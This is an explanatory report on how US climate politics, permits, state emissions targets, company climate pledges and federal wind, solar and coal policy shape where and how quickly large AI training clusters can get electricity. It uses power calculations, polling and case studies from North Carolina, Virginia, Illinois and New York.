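# How Climate Politics Shapes Where and How Fast AI Training Clusters Are Built

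## What a large training cluster needs, and who can allow or refuse it

An AI training cluster is a group of many thousands of specialized computer chips linked to train one AI model. Frontier compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run the most capable models, and the largest sites that supply it draw as much electricity as a city. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans have fought for decades, mostly under the heading of climate policy, over how fast to cut carbon dioxide emissions from power plants and which plants to build. This dispute affects companies that want to build large clusters because they need power plants, grid connections and permits.

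How much the fight matters to the company is less obvious. The parties disagree sharply about wind farms and coal plants, but some voters in both parties oppose data centers. Which disagreements can change where a cluster is built, or delay it, depends on what the cluster consumes and whose consent it needs.

### From chips to megawatts

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. AI chips exchange data constantly during training, so builders pack them tightly, which concentrates both the power and the heat. A standard cabinet of 72 chips from NVIDIA, the dominant maker, draws over 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. That much power is enough for 100 American homes and is about ten times what a cabinet in an ordinary data center uses.

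To get from a chip count to the power a whole site needs, multiply by the power of one chip and then by the overheads around it. Take 100,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, a model that NVIDIA makes by joining two pieces of silicon into one processor and that draws up to 1,400 watts. Epoch AI supplies the overhead factors:

- Chips alone: 100,000 × 1,400 watts = 140 megawatts.
- Add the other parts of each server, such as ordinary processors and internal links (× 1.53): 214 megawatts.
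- Add the networking and management machines between servers (× 1.14): 244 megawatts.
- Add cooling, lighting and losses in power equipment at peak (× 1.4): 342 megawatts.

The three factors multiply to 2.44, so the chips themselves take only about 40% of the power. The result is approximate, partly because Epoch AI derived the server factor from the preceding Blackwell generation. For companies with very efficient buildings, such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 for the last factor, which lowers the total to about 293 megawatts. Either way, the example cluster needs roughly a third of Seattle's average electricity demand. It would cost around $10 billion to build and equip, at Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor).

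Such calculations are uncertain. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI collected six separate estimates of the power of a single building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Estimates for the newest chips are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* cites an unofficial source that puts the rating of NVIDIA's Rubin chip at 2,300 watts, up from 1,800. At that rating, Epoch AI's factors imply that a 100-megawatt site would hold about 18,000 Rubin chips, but NVIDIA lists 40,000. Because 40,000 chips at 2,300 watts would use 92 megawatts before counting pumps and fans, NVIDIA is presumably assuming that the chips run well below their maximum. A utility planning for a new site faces the same uncertainty, a factor of about two.

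Better chips have not loosened the limit so far. NVIDIA advertises that Rubin can train a given model with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell, but the computing power used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. S&P Global, the financial data company, says that Google cut the energy used per Gemini prompt 33-fold in one year, but that total consumption still rises because people use models more when they are cheaper to run.

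Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that world AI data center capacity reached about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI projected 20 to 30 gigawatts for the United States alone by late 2027. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, forecast in July 2025 that the US industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Thirty gigawatts is only about 5% of US generating capacity. The country as a whole can probably supply that much, but finding several hundred megawatts at one site soon is much harder.

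### Why builders value months more than cents

No user waits for a reply during training, so a training cluster can be far from any city. Distance matters little even for models that answer users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 kilometers from Texas to New York, while a model that writes 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. A data center on the Moon would add about two seconds. Self-driving cars and some video games are exceptions because they need quick replies.

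Spreading one training run over several sites is less convenient than using one site, because each link between sites can fail. Epoch AI's best guess was that companies would keep most large runs at one site for the next two years, though it was far from certain of this. A builder therefore looks for a lot of power at one site and cares little where in the country that site is, so it can choose among states with different politics.

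The builder is also in a hurry. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centers, estimates that a company renting out AI computing power can earn $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, a 400-megawatt site that opens six months early brings in an extra $2 billion or more. At full load, the site uses about 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs $35 million a year. The owner could pay five cents more for ten years, or $1.75 billion, and still be better off than a rival who waited six months for cheaper power. Revenue is not profit, so this comparison somewhat overstates the value of opening early, but only a large correction would reverse the result.

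More recent figures are larger. In 2026 SemiAnalysis put the revenue from selling access to leading models at up to $100 billion per gigawatt a year, and called paying twice as much for faster power a "no-brainer". The revenue figure is the firm's own modeled estimate and applies only to capacity that serves paying customers. A cluster used for training earns nothing directly, and the reason to hurry is that a competitor may finish a better model first. Actual prices are stronger evidence. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX was selling computing power with a lead time of three to five months at $30–50 million per megawatt a year, several times the earlier rate. Some of that premium surely reflects a general shortage of chips, though it is hard to say how much.

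This is why the industry cares about time to power, the time from choosing a site to having enough electricity to run it. A cluster can't open until its slowest part is ready, and that is seldom the building. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives 18 to 24 months to design and construct a large data center, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. But the wait for a grid connection has reached six years or more in key markets, according to S&P Global, and a new power plant can easily take more than five. A company that waited for a grid connection could have a finished building without power for four years. Many companies instead build on-site generation, power plants at or beside the data center that serve it directly, and connect to the grid later.

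Four researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The sums above give some reason to agree, since a company that can afford double the usual price has ways around a queue, though it has fewer ways around an official who refuses a permit.

### The approvals, and who holds them

A large site in the United States needs roughly five kinds of approval. Developers pursue several at once, but the approvals are listed below in the order in which a refusal would usually stop a project.

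| Approval | Who decides | How they get the job |
|---|---|---|
| Land use (zoning, building permits) | County board, city or town council | Local elections |
| Air permit | State environmental agency, or in some areas a county or regional one, under the federal Clean Air Act | Governors usually appoint the agency's head or board; the president appoints the head of the federal Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees the states |
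| Grid connection | The local utility; the grid operator that runs the regional network; the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for interstate lines and markets | Utilities and grid operators hold no public office; the president nominates FERC's members and the Senate confirms them |
| New generation | State utility commission or siting board; federal agencies for nuclear plants and for projects on federal land or offshore | Governors appoint utility commissioners in most states; voters elect them in about ten, including Georgia and Arizona |
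| Tax breaks | State legislature and governor; counties and cities for property tax | State and local elections |

A developer needs approval from the county or city first, and a refusal there is the hardest to get around. A grid connection is useless if the site isn't zoned for a data center. Local officials also answer to the people who would live next door. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (2026), by Georgetown University graduate student Lam Tran, reviews the politics. In 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, threw out the entire town council after it approved an Amazon data center. Many cities leave party labels off the ballot in council elections, so these votes don't closely follow national party lines.

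Nearly every large site needs an air permit because data centers keep diesel generators for emergencies. Plans for one site Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of them. The Clean Air Act's major permitting requirements apply to facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI calculates that about a gigawatt of generators could pass that threshold within hours. This keeps diesel in a backup role and gives a state agency a say even when all of a site's everyday power comes from the grid.

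The utility is the first to decide whether a cluster gets a grid connection. Utilities now often ask a large load, a single customer that draws tens of megawatts or more, for a big deposit or a promise to pay for power whether or not it uses it. SemiAnalysis notes that the utility often owes no penalty if it delivers late. A state commission sets the utility's rates, and commissioners can lose their seats over those rates. Tran recounts that in 2025 Democrats took two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission by more than 25 points after campaigning largely on rising utility bills.

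Whether a new power plant needs approval from the state utility commission depends on who builds it. A regulated utility that wants its customers to pay for a plant must generally persuade the commission that they need it. A company that builds its own gas plant on its own land often doesn't need the commission's approval, but it still needs an air permit. SemiAnalysis reports that developers are planning on-site plants of five gigawatts and more in Texas, where permits for them are easier to get. The president's party matters most where a federal agency issues the permit, as it does for reactors, offshore wind farms, and solar farms on public land.

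Unlike the other requirements, tax breaks are not essential for a site to go ahead, but they are still valuable. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a 6% sales tax on them would come to about $1.6 billion, or about seven weeks of operation at the cloud revenue rate above. A state that ends its exemption becomes less attractive, but it could roughly make up the difference by offering power two months sooner.

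The White House has much less control over these approvals than its public role suggests. President Trump's Executive Order 14318 directed federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers, including those on federal land, but it does not bind county boards. Congress could override local decisions, either to allow data centers or to block them. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would impose a nationwide moratorium (a temporary legal ban) on new data centers.

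### Where the parties divide

Democrats and Republicans are far apart on climate change itself. In an April 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, 63% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans called it a very big problem for the country, counting independents with the party they lean toward (Gracia and Shepard 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). Of the 13 problems in the survey, climate change ranked last among Republicans. Among Democrats it ranked seventh, behind health care costs and inflation, which matters when the complaint about a data center is that it raises electric bills. In a March survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about climate change (Kennedy and Pula 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate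 Change*). Among Republicans, 48% of those under 30 said so, compared with 21% of those 50 and over.

Opinion about power plants follows the same pattern, but less evenly. In March 2026 Gallup asked whether the country should put more, less or the same emphasis on each energy source. The table's figures come from Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*.

| Want more emphasis on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
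|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 81% | 22% | 59 |
| Solar | 87% | 38% | 49 |
| Natural gas | 28% | 59% | 31 |
| Coal | 9% | 39% | 30 |
| Nuclear | 42% | 52% | 10 |

Coal lacks majority support even among Republicans. The partisan gap is narrowest for nuclear power, and it has narrowed because Democratic support has risen ten points since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), based on a second poll in the same month, found a similar divide, with 71% of Republicans putting fossil fuels ahead of wind and solar and 83% of Democrats doing the reverse. Much of this divide is recent, as the share of Republicans who give priority to renewable energy has fallen from 65% in 2020 to 28% now. Republicans have also come to see wind and solar as unreliable, which is a serious objection for data centers because they want firm power, available at any hour in any weather.

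These numbers bear on two disputes, and there is a third that people often fold into them.

One dispute is over whether, and how fast, to cut emissions. It takes place in state legislatures and among federal regulators, over measures such as a clean electricity standard, a law that requires a rising share of a state's power to come from low-carbon sources. The outcome affects a cluster only indirectly, through what its utility may build and sell.

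Which plants to build is a separate question from emissions, because people can agree about emissions and still disagree about reactors, or want a reactor for reasons unrelated to carbon. Utility commissions, air agencies and federal permitting offices settle most of these questions case by case. The party in power can change which plant is chosen, and that can change when a cluster opens.

Majorities of both parties, 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, oppose a data center in their own area, according to Gallup polling in Grist's *America’s data center backlash is bipartisan*. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI more broadly. When Pew asked in July 2026 which party people agreed with on AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither, according to Pew Research Center's *Republican Party advantage on immigration narrows*. On the environment and climate, 44% chose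 the Democrats and 30% the Republicans. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of technology, argues that heavy electricity use is a problem only if it raises household bills, weakens the grid or harms the environment. Many opponents would agree, but they think these harms are already happening to them.

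A rough way to tell the disputes apart is to ask whether the objectors would drop their objections if the site ran on solar panels and batteries. Someone worried about the state's carbon total might, but a neighbor worried about noise, water or farmland would not. Solar panels on that scale would also take up much more farmland. A single bill can combine climate rules with other concerns. Tran describes a Minnesota bill that would require the largest data centers to use at least 65% carbon-free electricity, file environmental impact statements and pay into energy programs for low-income households. A company could fully meet the electricity requirement and still lose the zoning vote.

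## State emissions targets and company climate pledges

In 2025, 24 US states, plus Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, had zero-carbon targets for around the middle of the century, according to the North Carolina Sustainable Energy Association, an advocacy group cited in Ouzts's *N.C. governor vetoes bill that would have delayed clean energy goal*. A target matters to a company planning a training cluster when it binds the company's utility, because it then limits which plants the utility may build, keep open or buy from.

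### How a target binds a utility

A clean electricity standard requires a utility to hand in certificates each year for a set percentage of the electricity it sells. The owner of a qualifying plant receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour the plant generates. Suppose the requirement is 40% and a cluster adds one gigawatt of demand, running at 90% of capacity over the year and using about 7.9 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours). The utility needs certificates for another 3.2 terawatt-hours and can get the other 4.7 from any source, so its emissions can rise while it complies in full.

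A utility that falls short usually pays a fee for each missing megawatt-hour, which Virginia's law initially set at $45. At that rate, missing the whole extra obligation would cost about $142 million a year, or 1.8 cents for each kilowatt-hour the cluster uses. A company that values opening six months early could easily afford that.

Unlike a percentage standard, an emissions cap limits total tons, and the limit stays the same when electricity sales grow. Any emissions from serving a new customer must therefore be offset by cuts elsewhere. A percentage standard becomes just as strict as it approaches 100%, because it leaves no sales uncovered.

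Laws of both kinds tend to allow exceptions. Virginia's exempts a utility that can show that compliance would "threaten the reliability or security of electric service to customers" (quoted in American Action Forum's *Meeting AI Data Center Power Demand in Virginia*). A utility that must supply another gigawatt can therefore build clean plants, as legislators intended, or it can keep an old plant open, build a gas plant under an exemption, or ask the legislature for a weaker target. Timing favors keeping the old plant open, because a cluster can be ready years before a new power plant.

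### What one gigawatt emits

The Environmental Protection Agency's standard emission factors are 0.181 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat for natural gas and 0.318 for bituminous coal. A plant's emission rate per kilowatt-hour of electricity is its fuel's factor divided by the share of heat the plant turns into electricity. The shares below are typical values. A combined-cycle plant turns the largest share into electricity because it also uses the exhaust heat of its gas turbine to drive a steam turbine.

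The last column compares the result with a limit North Carolina set on its main utility's emissions. Until 2025, state law required a 70% cut from 2005 levels by 2030. The utility emitted roughly 76 million short tons (69 million metric tons) in 2005, so the limit for 2030 was about 20.7 million metric tons.

| Plant supplying the cluster | Heat turned into electricity | Kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour | Million metric tons a year | Share of North Carolina's former 2030 limit |
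|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 53% | 0.34 | 2.7 | 13% |
| Simple gas turbine | 35% | 0.52 | 4.1 | 20% |
| Coal | 33% | 0.96 | 7.6 | 37% |

A cluster is a large problem for a power-sector emissions target but a small one for an economy-wide target. Two gigawatts of clusters running on efficient gas would emit about as much as Belews Creek, a large coal plant in North Carolina. That plant released 5.5 million tons in 2022, according to Inside Climate News' *In Its New Carbon Plan, Duke Energy Gambles on Coal*. New York's former 2030 limit was about 246 million tons for the whole economy, including cars and furnaces. One gigawatt would use 1–3% of that.

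A utility's average mix is the wrong basis for this estimate because extra demand falls mostly on gas and coal plants. Reactors already run at nearly full capacity, and wind output can't be raised on demand. Dominion Energy, which serves most of Virginia's data centers, got 58% of its power from gas in mid-2025, 25% from nuclear plants, 14% from renewables and 3% from coal, according to American Action Forum. At those shares a gigawatt would account for about 1.8 million tons, but the true addition is probably closer to the figures in the table.

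### Four states under the same pressure

North Carolina's 2021 climate law passed with votes from both parties. It required Duke Energy, the state's dominant utility, to meet a 2030 carbon limit and reach carbon neutrality by 2050. The Republican-controlled North Carolina General Assembly's *The Power Bill Reduction Act* (2025) removed the 2030 limit but kept the 2050 target. Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat, vetoed the bill, but on July 29, 2025 the Senate overrode him 30–18 and the House 74–46, according to Carolina Journal's *NCGA overrides vetoes of carbon bill, privacy act*. Business North Carolina's *Legislators override Stein, repeal interim carbon-cut goal* reports that seven of the eleven House Democrats who had first voted for the bill switched to support the veto.

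Sponsors gave cost as the main reason. They relied on an estimate by the Public Staff, the state's consumer advocate, that repeal would save $13 billion in construction by 2050. Data centers came up as one part of a general growth in demand, along with factories and new residents. The same analysis gives little comfort to anyone who expected repeal to speed up construction. It projected that without the 2030 limit Duke would build 11,700 fewer megawatts over the next decade:

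- 7,200 fewer of solar and batteries
- 4,500 fewer of wind
- 1,400 fewer of combined-cycle gas
- 300 fewer of nuclear
- 1,700 more of simple gas turbines

The likely explanation, according to experts Ouzts consulted, is that without a carbon limit it is cheaper to run existing coal and gas plants more than to build new ones. Researchers at North Carolina State University calculated that the extra fuel could cost customers $23 billion by 2050 if gas prices were high, or $13 billion in present value, which would cancel the savings. That is a worst case, and the Public Staff has not published its model's assumptions. The direction of the result still matters because a binding target can force a utility to build the new capacity a cluster needs.

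Two months after the override, Duke proposed to burn coal at Belews Creek until 2040, four years longer than planned. *Duke Energy to keep 3 NC coal plants open past retirement* (Dabbs, 2025) reports that the company blamed demand growing "at an unprecedented pace", partly because of AI. In November 2026 the North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) allowed some coal units to run longer and approved plans for about 3,840 megawatts of new gas, up to 2,300 of solar and up to 2,700 of batteries. The commission called its order unanimous and bipartisan. Opponents quoted in *NC Utilities Commission Issues Carbon Plan* (Rawe) said the commission trusted Duke's demand forecasts too much, because they include data centers that may never be built.

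The commission had shown some of the same doubt in September, when it denied Duke Energy's request for a gas turbine. DiGangi reports that Duke had not established to what extent the plant was meant to serve data centers (*North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost*, 2026).

Virginia Democrats passed the Virginia Clean Economy Act in 2020, largely on party lines. It bars new fossil fuel plants and requires Dominion to sell only carbon-free power by 2045. Republican governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed most of the clean energy bills that reached him in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Virginia governor vetoes more energy storage* (2025). His Democratic successor, Abigail Spanberger, signed a bill to rejoin the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market in which power plants buy a permit for each ton they emit. She presented it as a way to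 lower long-term energy costs. The legislature also expanded the 2020 law in 2026, raising Dominion's target for short-duration batteries more than fivefold, to 16 gigawatts by 2045.

Virginia's climate law is stricter than it was, but the utility Dominion is still expanding its gas fleet. Electricity demand has put more pressure on the law than any vote has. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimated that data centers could use 41–59% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, up from about 25% (CleanTechnica, 2026). Dominion expects them to make up half its sales by 2035. Ouzts's *Virginia kept its climate law. Dominion sees a loophole* describes how the utility used the law's reliability exemption in 2025 to win approval for a one-gigawatt gas plant in Chesterfield County. Dominion now wants to build a three-gigawatt plant in rural Cumberland County, which would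 emit about 8 million tons a year if it ran at 90% of capacity.

Illinois may delay its required emissions cuts, largely because of data centers. A 2021 law written by Democrats schedules the closure of fossil fuel plants, but it also requires state agencies to check for coming power shortages. A plan to fix a shortage "may reduce or delay" the required cuts, according to a presentation by the Illinois Power Agency (2026). In December 2025 the agencies forecast shortfalls from 2029 in the north of the state and from 2031 downstate, which ArentFox Schiff's *Illinois’ Data Center Boom* attributes largely to data centers. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator who leads on energy, said the legislators had tried "to expect the unexpected", which turned out to be data centers. He told reporters that Illinois would rely on gas for longer, according to Capitol Fax's *State report* (2025).

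In November 2026, regulators proposed letting 11 gas- and oil-fired plants stay open up to three years longer, until 2033 (Miller, 2026, *Isabel’s morning briefing*). By then the forecast for downstate shortages had moved from 2031 to as early as 2027, so all of these dates may be unreliable. No legislator has voted for the delay. The Illinois Commerce Commission will review it in 2027, and the Sierra Club expects challenges there and in the legislature.

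A separate Illinois bill, the POWER Act, would require data centers to bring new clean power. Gopal (2026), in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*, reports that talks broke down in December, leaving a short January session as the last chance to pass the bill. This happened even though Democrats hold the state's governorship and both legislative chambers.

New York made the largest retreat of the four, though the stated reasons had little to do with data centers. Its 2019 law required emissions 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 and 85% below by 2050. The state missed its 2024 deadline for writing the regulations, environmental groups sued, and a judge told Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, to issue the rules or get the law changed. She got it changed by holding out in budget talks that ran almost two months late, according to *State Budget Thrashes Landmark Climate Law*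 (Ajasa and Garber, 2026). The revised law replaces the 2030 requirement with a 60% cut by 2040, binding only as far as is "feasible and cost effective", with regulations due by the end of 2028.

The budget measure passed the Senate 52–11 and the Assembly 109–34. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Concede on Climate Law Delay, Insurance Cap* (2026) reports that several Republicans voted for it because their party had wanted the climate rollback for years, and that most Democrats voted for it after resisting it. Because the measure also covered car insurance and social media, the vote totals are a poor gauge of opinion on climate. Hochul justified the delay by citing household bills and the Trump administration's "full-on assault on renewables", as quoted in ESG Today's *New York Governor Signs Law Pushing Back State Climate Goals*.

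New York also changed how it counts emissions. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026), the state now measures methane's warming over 100 years instead of 20 and ignores emissions from producing and moving fuel outside its borders. An efficient gas plant powering a gigawatt cluster burns close to a million tons of gas a year. If another 2% leaked on the way from other states, the old method would have counted that methane as about 84 times its weight in carbon dioxide, adding 1.6 million tons to the plant's own 2.7 million. The new method counts the leak as zero, so the state's figure for the same plant falls by more than a third.

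New York has separate electricity targets of 70% renewable by 2030 and zero emissions by 2040, which the utility regulator can suspend without the legislature. The test for suspension, reproduced by the legal database Casemine, includes a finding that the program impedes "safe and adequate electric service". In May 2025, *New York defers on renewable targets* (French, 2025) listed rising demand, cost and the federal blocking of offshore wind as the reasons the 2030 goal was out of reach. An industry group, the Coalition for Safe and Reliable Energy, petitioned for a suspension hearing in January 2026, according to a filing by the Independent Power Producers of New York (2026). Republican senator Tom O'Mara has also called for one, in a statement published by the New York State Senate. Hochul instead dealt with data centers through an executive order that temporarily stopped new permits, according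 to *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* (French, 2026).

Party explains some of this record. The fate of Virginia's clean energy bills depended on who was governor, and Republicans cast most of the votes for North Carolina's repeal. But Democrats run the states that postponed deadlines in 2026 or proposed to. S&P Global's *FACTBOX* (2026) finds that incumbent Democratic governors elsewhere are also accepting gas, and notes that Utah, which has a Republican governor, requires renewable power for data centers. *Elections set up national battleground over electricity* (Marshall, Stevenson and Behr, 2025) reports that New Jersey had stuck to its climate goals as of November 2025.

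### What the companies promised, and how they count

The four largest US data center builders adopted their climate targets before the AI boom. Google and Meta aimed for net-zero emissions by 2030, including their suppliers' emissions. Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon than it emits, and Amazon set a net-zero target for 2040.

Emissions have mostly risen since the companies made their pledges. Google reported 11.5 million tons for 2024, 51% above 2019. Microsoft's emissions for its 2024 fiscal year were about 23% above 2020. Amazon, whose total includes a large delivery business, reported 68 million tons for 2024, up 6% in a year. Meta reported roughly 7 million for 2023. These figures predate most of the largest clusters. Much of the increase comes from making chips, steel and concrete, and buying clean electricity cannot offset those emissions.

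The companies' claims about electricity depend on annual matching. A company adds up the power it uses in a year and buys an equal amount of clean power, or certificates for it. Google has claimed a full match since 2017, Meta since 2020 and Amazon since 2023. Matching the gigawatt cluster's annual use of 7.9 terawatt-hours with solar power would take 3.6 gigawatts of panels running at a typical 25% of capacity. If the panels cover the cluster for ten hours a day and send their surplus to the grid, the cluster runs on grid power for the other 14 hours. If that power comes from efficient gas plants, generating it emits about 1.6 million tons a year, but the company reports none of those emissions.

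Defenders of annual matching reply that the midday solar surplus fully offsets a company's emissions by displacing gas power elsewhere. This is true where gas plants run at noon, but where solar already meets most midday demand, the surplus displaces other solar power instead.

Hourly matching closes the gap by requiring clean power from the same region in the same hour the electricity is used. Google has aimed to do this on every grid where it operates by 2030, and reached 66% in 2024. With solar alone, the cluster above would need to store about 12.6 gigawatt-hours to run overnight. That would take 3,150 megawatts of four-hour batteries, with no reserve for cloudy days. Under North Carolina's new plan, Duke's whole system would have up to 5,400 megawatts of batteries by 2034. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the emissions accounting rules most companies use, proposed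 adding hourly matching to them. Google has favored the hourly approach, while Amazon and Meta have backed a rival method that credits clean projects wherever they cut the most carbon.

Some companies also say less about their targets than they used to. In 2025 Google removed its 2030 net-zero goal from the main pages of its sustainability website and left it in an appendix to its annual report. Meanwhile, some politicians want to legally require data centers to buy clean energy. Democrats running for governor of Wisconsin back a rule that data centers bring their own. According to NRDC, an environmental group, the Illinois bill would count only energy projects that add new power and can deliver it where the data center is. It would also connect the cleanest data centers to the grid first, which could motivate developers in a hurry more than a fine would.

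### Whether targets slow clusters

American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues that Virginia's carbon-free rule limits the power available for AI. The environmental group NRDC makes nearly the same prediction. Its *Climate Polluter, or Climate Solver?* argues that if Virginia's utilities can't both keep power reliable and meet the carbon limits, "in-state data center growth will be checked". The two groups disagree about whether that would be bad.

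So far, four states have relaxed their emissions targets or proposed to. Virginia's regulators waived the rule, North Carolina repealed its 2030 limit, New York postponed its own, and Illinois proposes to delay closures. North Carolina's regulators did refuse a gas turbine, but that was 14 months after the repeal, and the main objection was cost.

A target can still delay a plant and raise its cost. The Southern Environmental Law Center sued over the Chesterfield plant's air permit, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Virginia, a magnet for data centers, is hit with environmental lawsuit*, though a plant can face such a suit in a state with no climate law. Dominion says state reviews of the Cumberland plant could last into 2028 and that the plant could open in 2033 at the earliest. The plant would need the county's approval, an air permit and a finding of need even without the climate law, which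 mainly adds a question to the review of need.

The law's 2045 deadline also leaves about 12 years to recover the plant's cost. If a gas plant cost $3 billion per gigawatt, twice Chesterfield's price, recovering that over 12 years instead of 36 would add about $167 million a year per gigawatt before interest, or roughly two cents per kilowatt-hour at 90% use. A cluster's owner could afford that, but households sharing the bill would notice it. This record omits companies that considered a strict state and built elsewhere, so the evidence is weaker on location than on speed.

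The opposite argument is that data centers speed up the shift to clean power, because rich customers with climate pledges sign the long contracts that get wind and solar farms built. This argument has some support. Virginia approved more than a gigawatt of storage combined with solar in April 2026. A consultant hired by two environmental groups found that, even on Dominion's own demand forecast, the cheapest way to meet the 2045 deadline included no new gas. The groups had an interest in that finding, but Dominion has not tested it fairly, because its request for bids at Cumberland accepts only gas and nuclear, not batteries.

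Duke's customers, including data centers, would pay for both the gas plants and the solar farms in the utility's North Carolina plan, but more of the energy would come from gas. The planned combined-cycle plants would generate about 14 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at 60% of capacity, while the planned solar would generate about 5 at 25%. Regulators can also hold up purchases that companies are willing to fund. The North Carolina commission paused Duke's solar and battery purchases earlier in 2026. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the pause made any purchase that year impossible and cost customers federal tax credits. The next solar farms in the plan are due between 2032 and 2034.

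## Federal fights over wind, solar and coal power

The federal tax credits that Duke's customers missed were already due to end early because Congress had cut them short in July 2025. That was one of several federal moves that year against wind and solar power and in favor of coal. Federal officials don't choose a utility's power plants, but they can change what a new plant costs, how long its permits take and whether an old one may close. These decisions affect a data center company indirectly, when its utility has less power to offer or can offer it only later. Because plants take years to plan and build, much of the effect of a 2025 decision comes around 2028 or later.

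### The early end of the tax credits

The main credit covered 30% of the cost of a wind or solar project, and developers had expected it to last until 2032. House Republicans passed the budget law that ended it by 218 to 214, according to Bush (2025). The law set two deadlines:

- A project that began construction by July 4, 2026 keeps the credit if it is finished within about four years, which means the end of 2030 for one begun in 2026.
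- A project begun later gets the credit only if it is running by the end of 2027.

A solar farm started in December 2026 would have about 13 months to open and still qualify for the tax credit. Battery projects started through 2033 can still qualify for their credit, with limits on Chinese parts.

The deadlines made the definition of "begun" worth a lot of money. Developers had long been able to qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost, for example on transformers. Days after signing the law, President Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten the test. Canary Media's *Wind and solar developers face a year of hard calls* quotes a financier who called this "a significant departure" from what developers had planned for. In August 2025 the Treasury ended the 5% option for all but small solar projects and required physical work instead. Some states tried to help projects meet the deadlines. Maine,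 for example, looked for ways to fast-track its projects, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*.

The credit is small compared with the revenue of a cluster that rents out its computing power. Solar farms that opened in 2025 cost a median of $1.69 per watt, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figure cited in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). At that price, the 3.6 gigawatts of panels needed to match a one-gigawatt cluster's annual use would cost about $6.1 billion. The lost credit would be $1.8 billion, or about two months of the cluster's revenue. A utility that builds the same panels for all its customers has no such revenue, and losing the credit adds about 0.8 cents to each kilowatt-hour over 30 years, before interest.

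In the short run, the law has probably sped up construction, because developers hurried to start before the deadline. Construction slows later, when the projects that qualified are finished and fewer new ones follow.

### Permits for wind and solar on land

Money can make up for a lost tax credit more easily than for a permitting delay. In July 2025 the Interior Department, which manages much of the federal government's land, began requiring the secretary's office to approve routine decisions on wind and solar projects. New approvals on federal land nearly stopped, according to Heatmap's *Trump's Permit Freeze Prompts Some Solar to Eye Exits*.

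This affects data centers in Nevada, where the utility NV Energy was building a transmission line, Greenlink, partly to carry desert solar power to a growing number of them. Within weeks of the new reviews, NV Energy asked federal regulators to let solar developers leave the queue for a grid connection without the usual penalty, because their projects might no longer be viable. The solar industry backed the request. The state's Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, had already raised concerns that the freeze was also holding up projects on private land.

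The federal government owns about 80% of Nevada but only about 2% of Texas, so the same freeze can stall most large solar farms in Nevada and hardly affect those in Texas. This gives a company that wants new solar power for a cluster a reason to prefer Texas that is unrelated to the state's own climate policy.

Wind farms need other federal clearances wherever they are built. The Federal Aviation Administration checks tall structures, and the Pentagon checks for interference with radar and training flights. Trump froze federal wind permits on his first day in office in 2025, and a federal judge in Massachusetts threw out the freeze that December. Slow reviews can have much the same effect as a freeze, without a formal order for a court to strike down. By June 2026, senators of both parties had backed an amendment that would give the Pentagon 180 days to decide on an energy project (Bloomberg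 Government, *Defense Permitting Amendment Seeks to Unclog Wind Energy Logjam*, 2026).

The conflict eased somewhat in early 2026. The Interior Department said it was processing solar and onshore wind permits, which helped restart talks in Congress, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Energy Spotlight Permitting Certainty* (2026). Tiber Creek is a lobbying firm, and processing permits does not necessarily mean granting many of them.

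### Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind

Offshore wind farms are the most exposed to federal decisions because they stand in federal waters. Of these, Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind matters most to data centers because it belongs to Dominion, the utility that serves most of those in Virginia. It is the largest offshore wind farm in the country, and its 176 turbines will have a capacity of 2.6 gigawatts. If it runs at about 42% of capacity, it will generate some 9.5 terawatt-hours a year, a little more than a one-gigawatt cluster uses.

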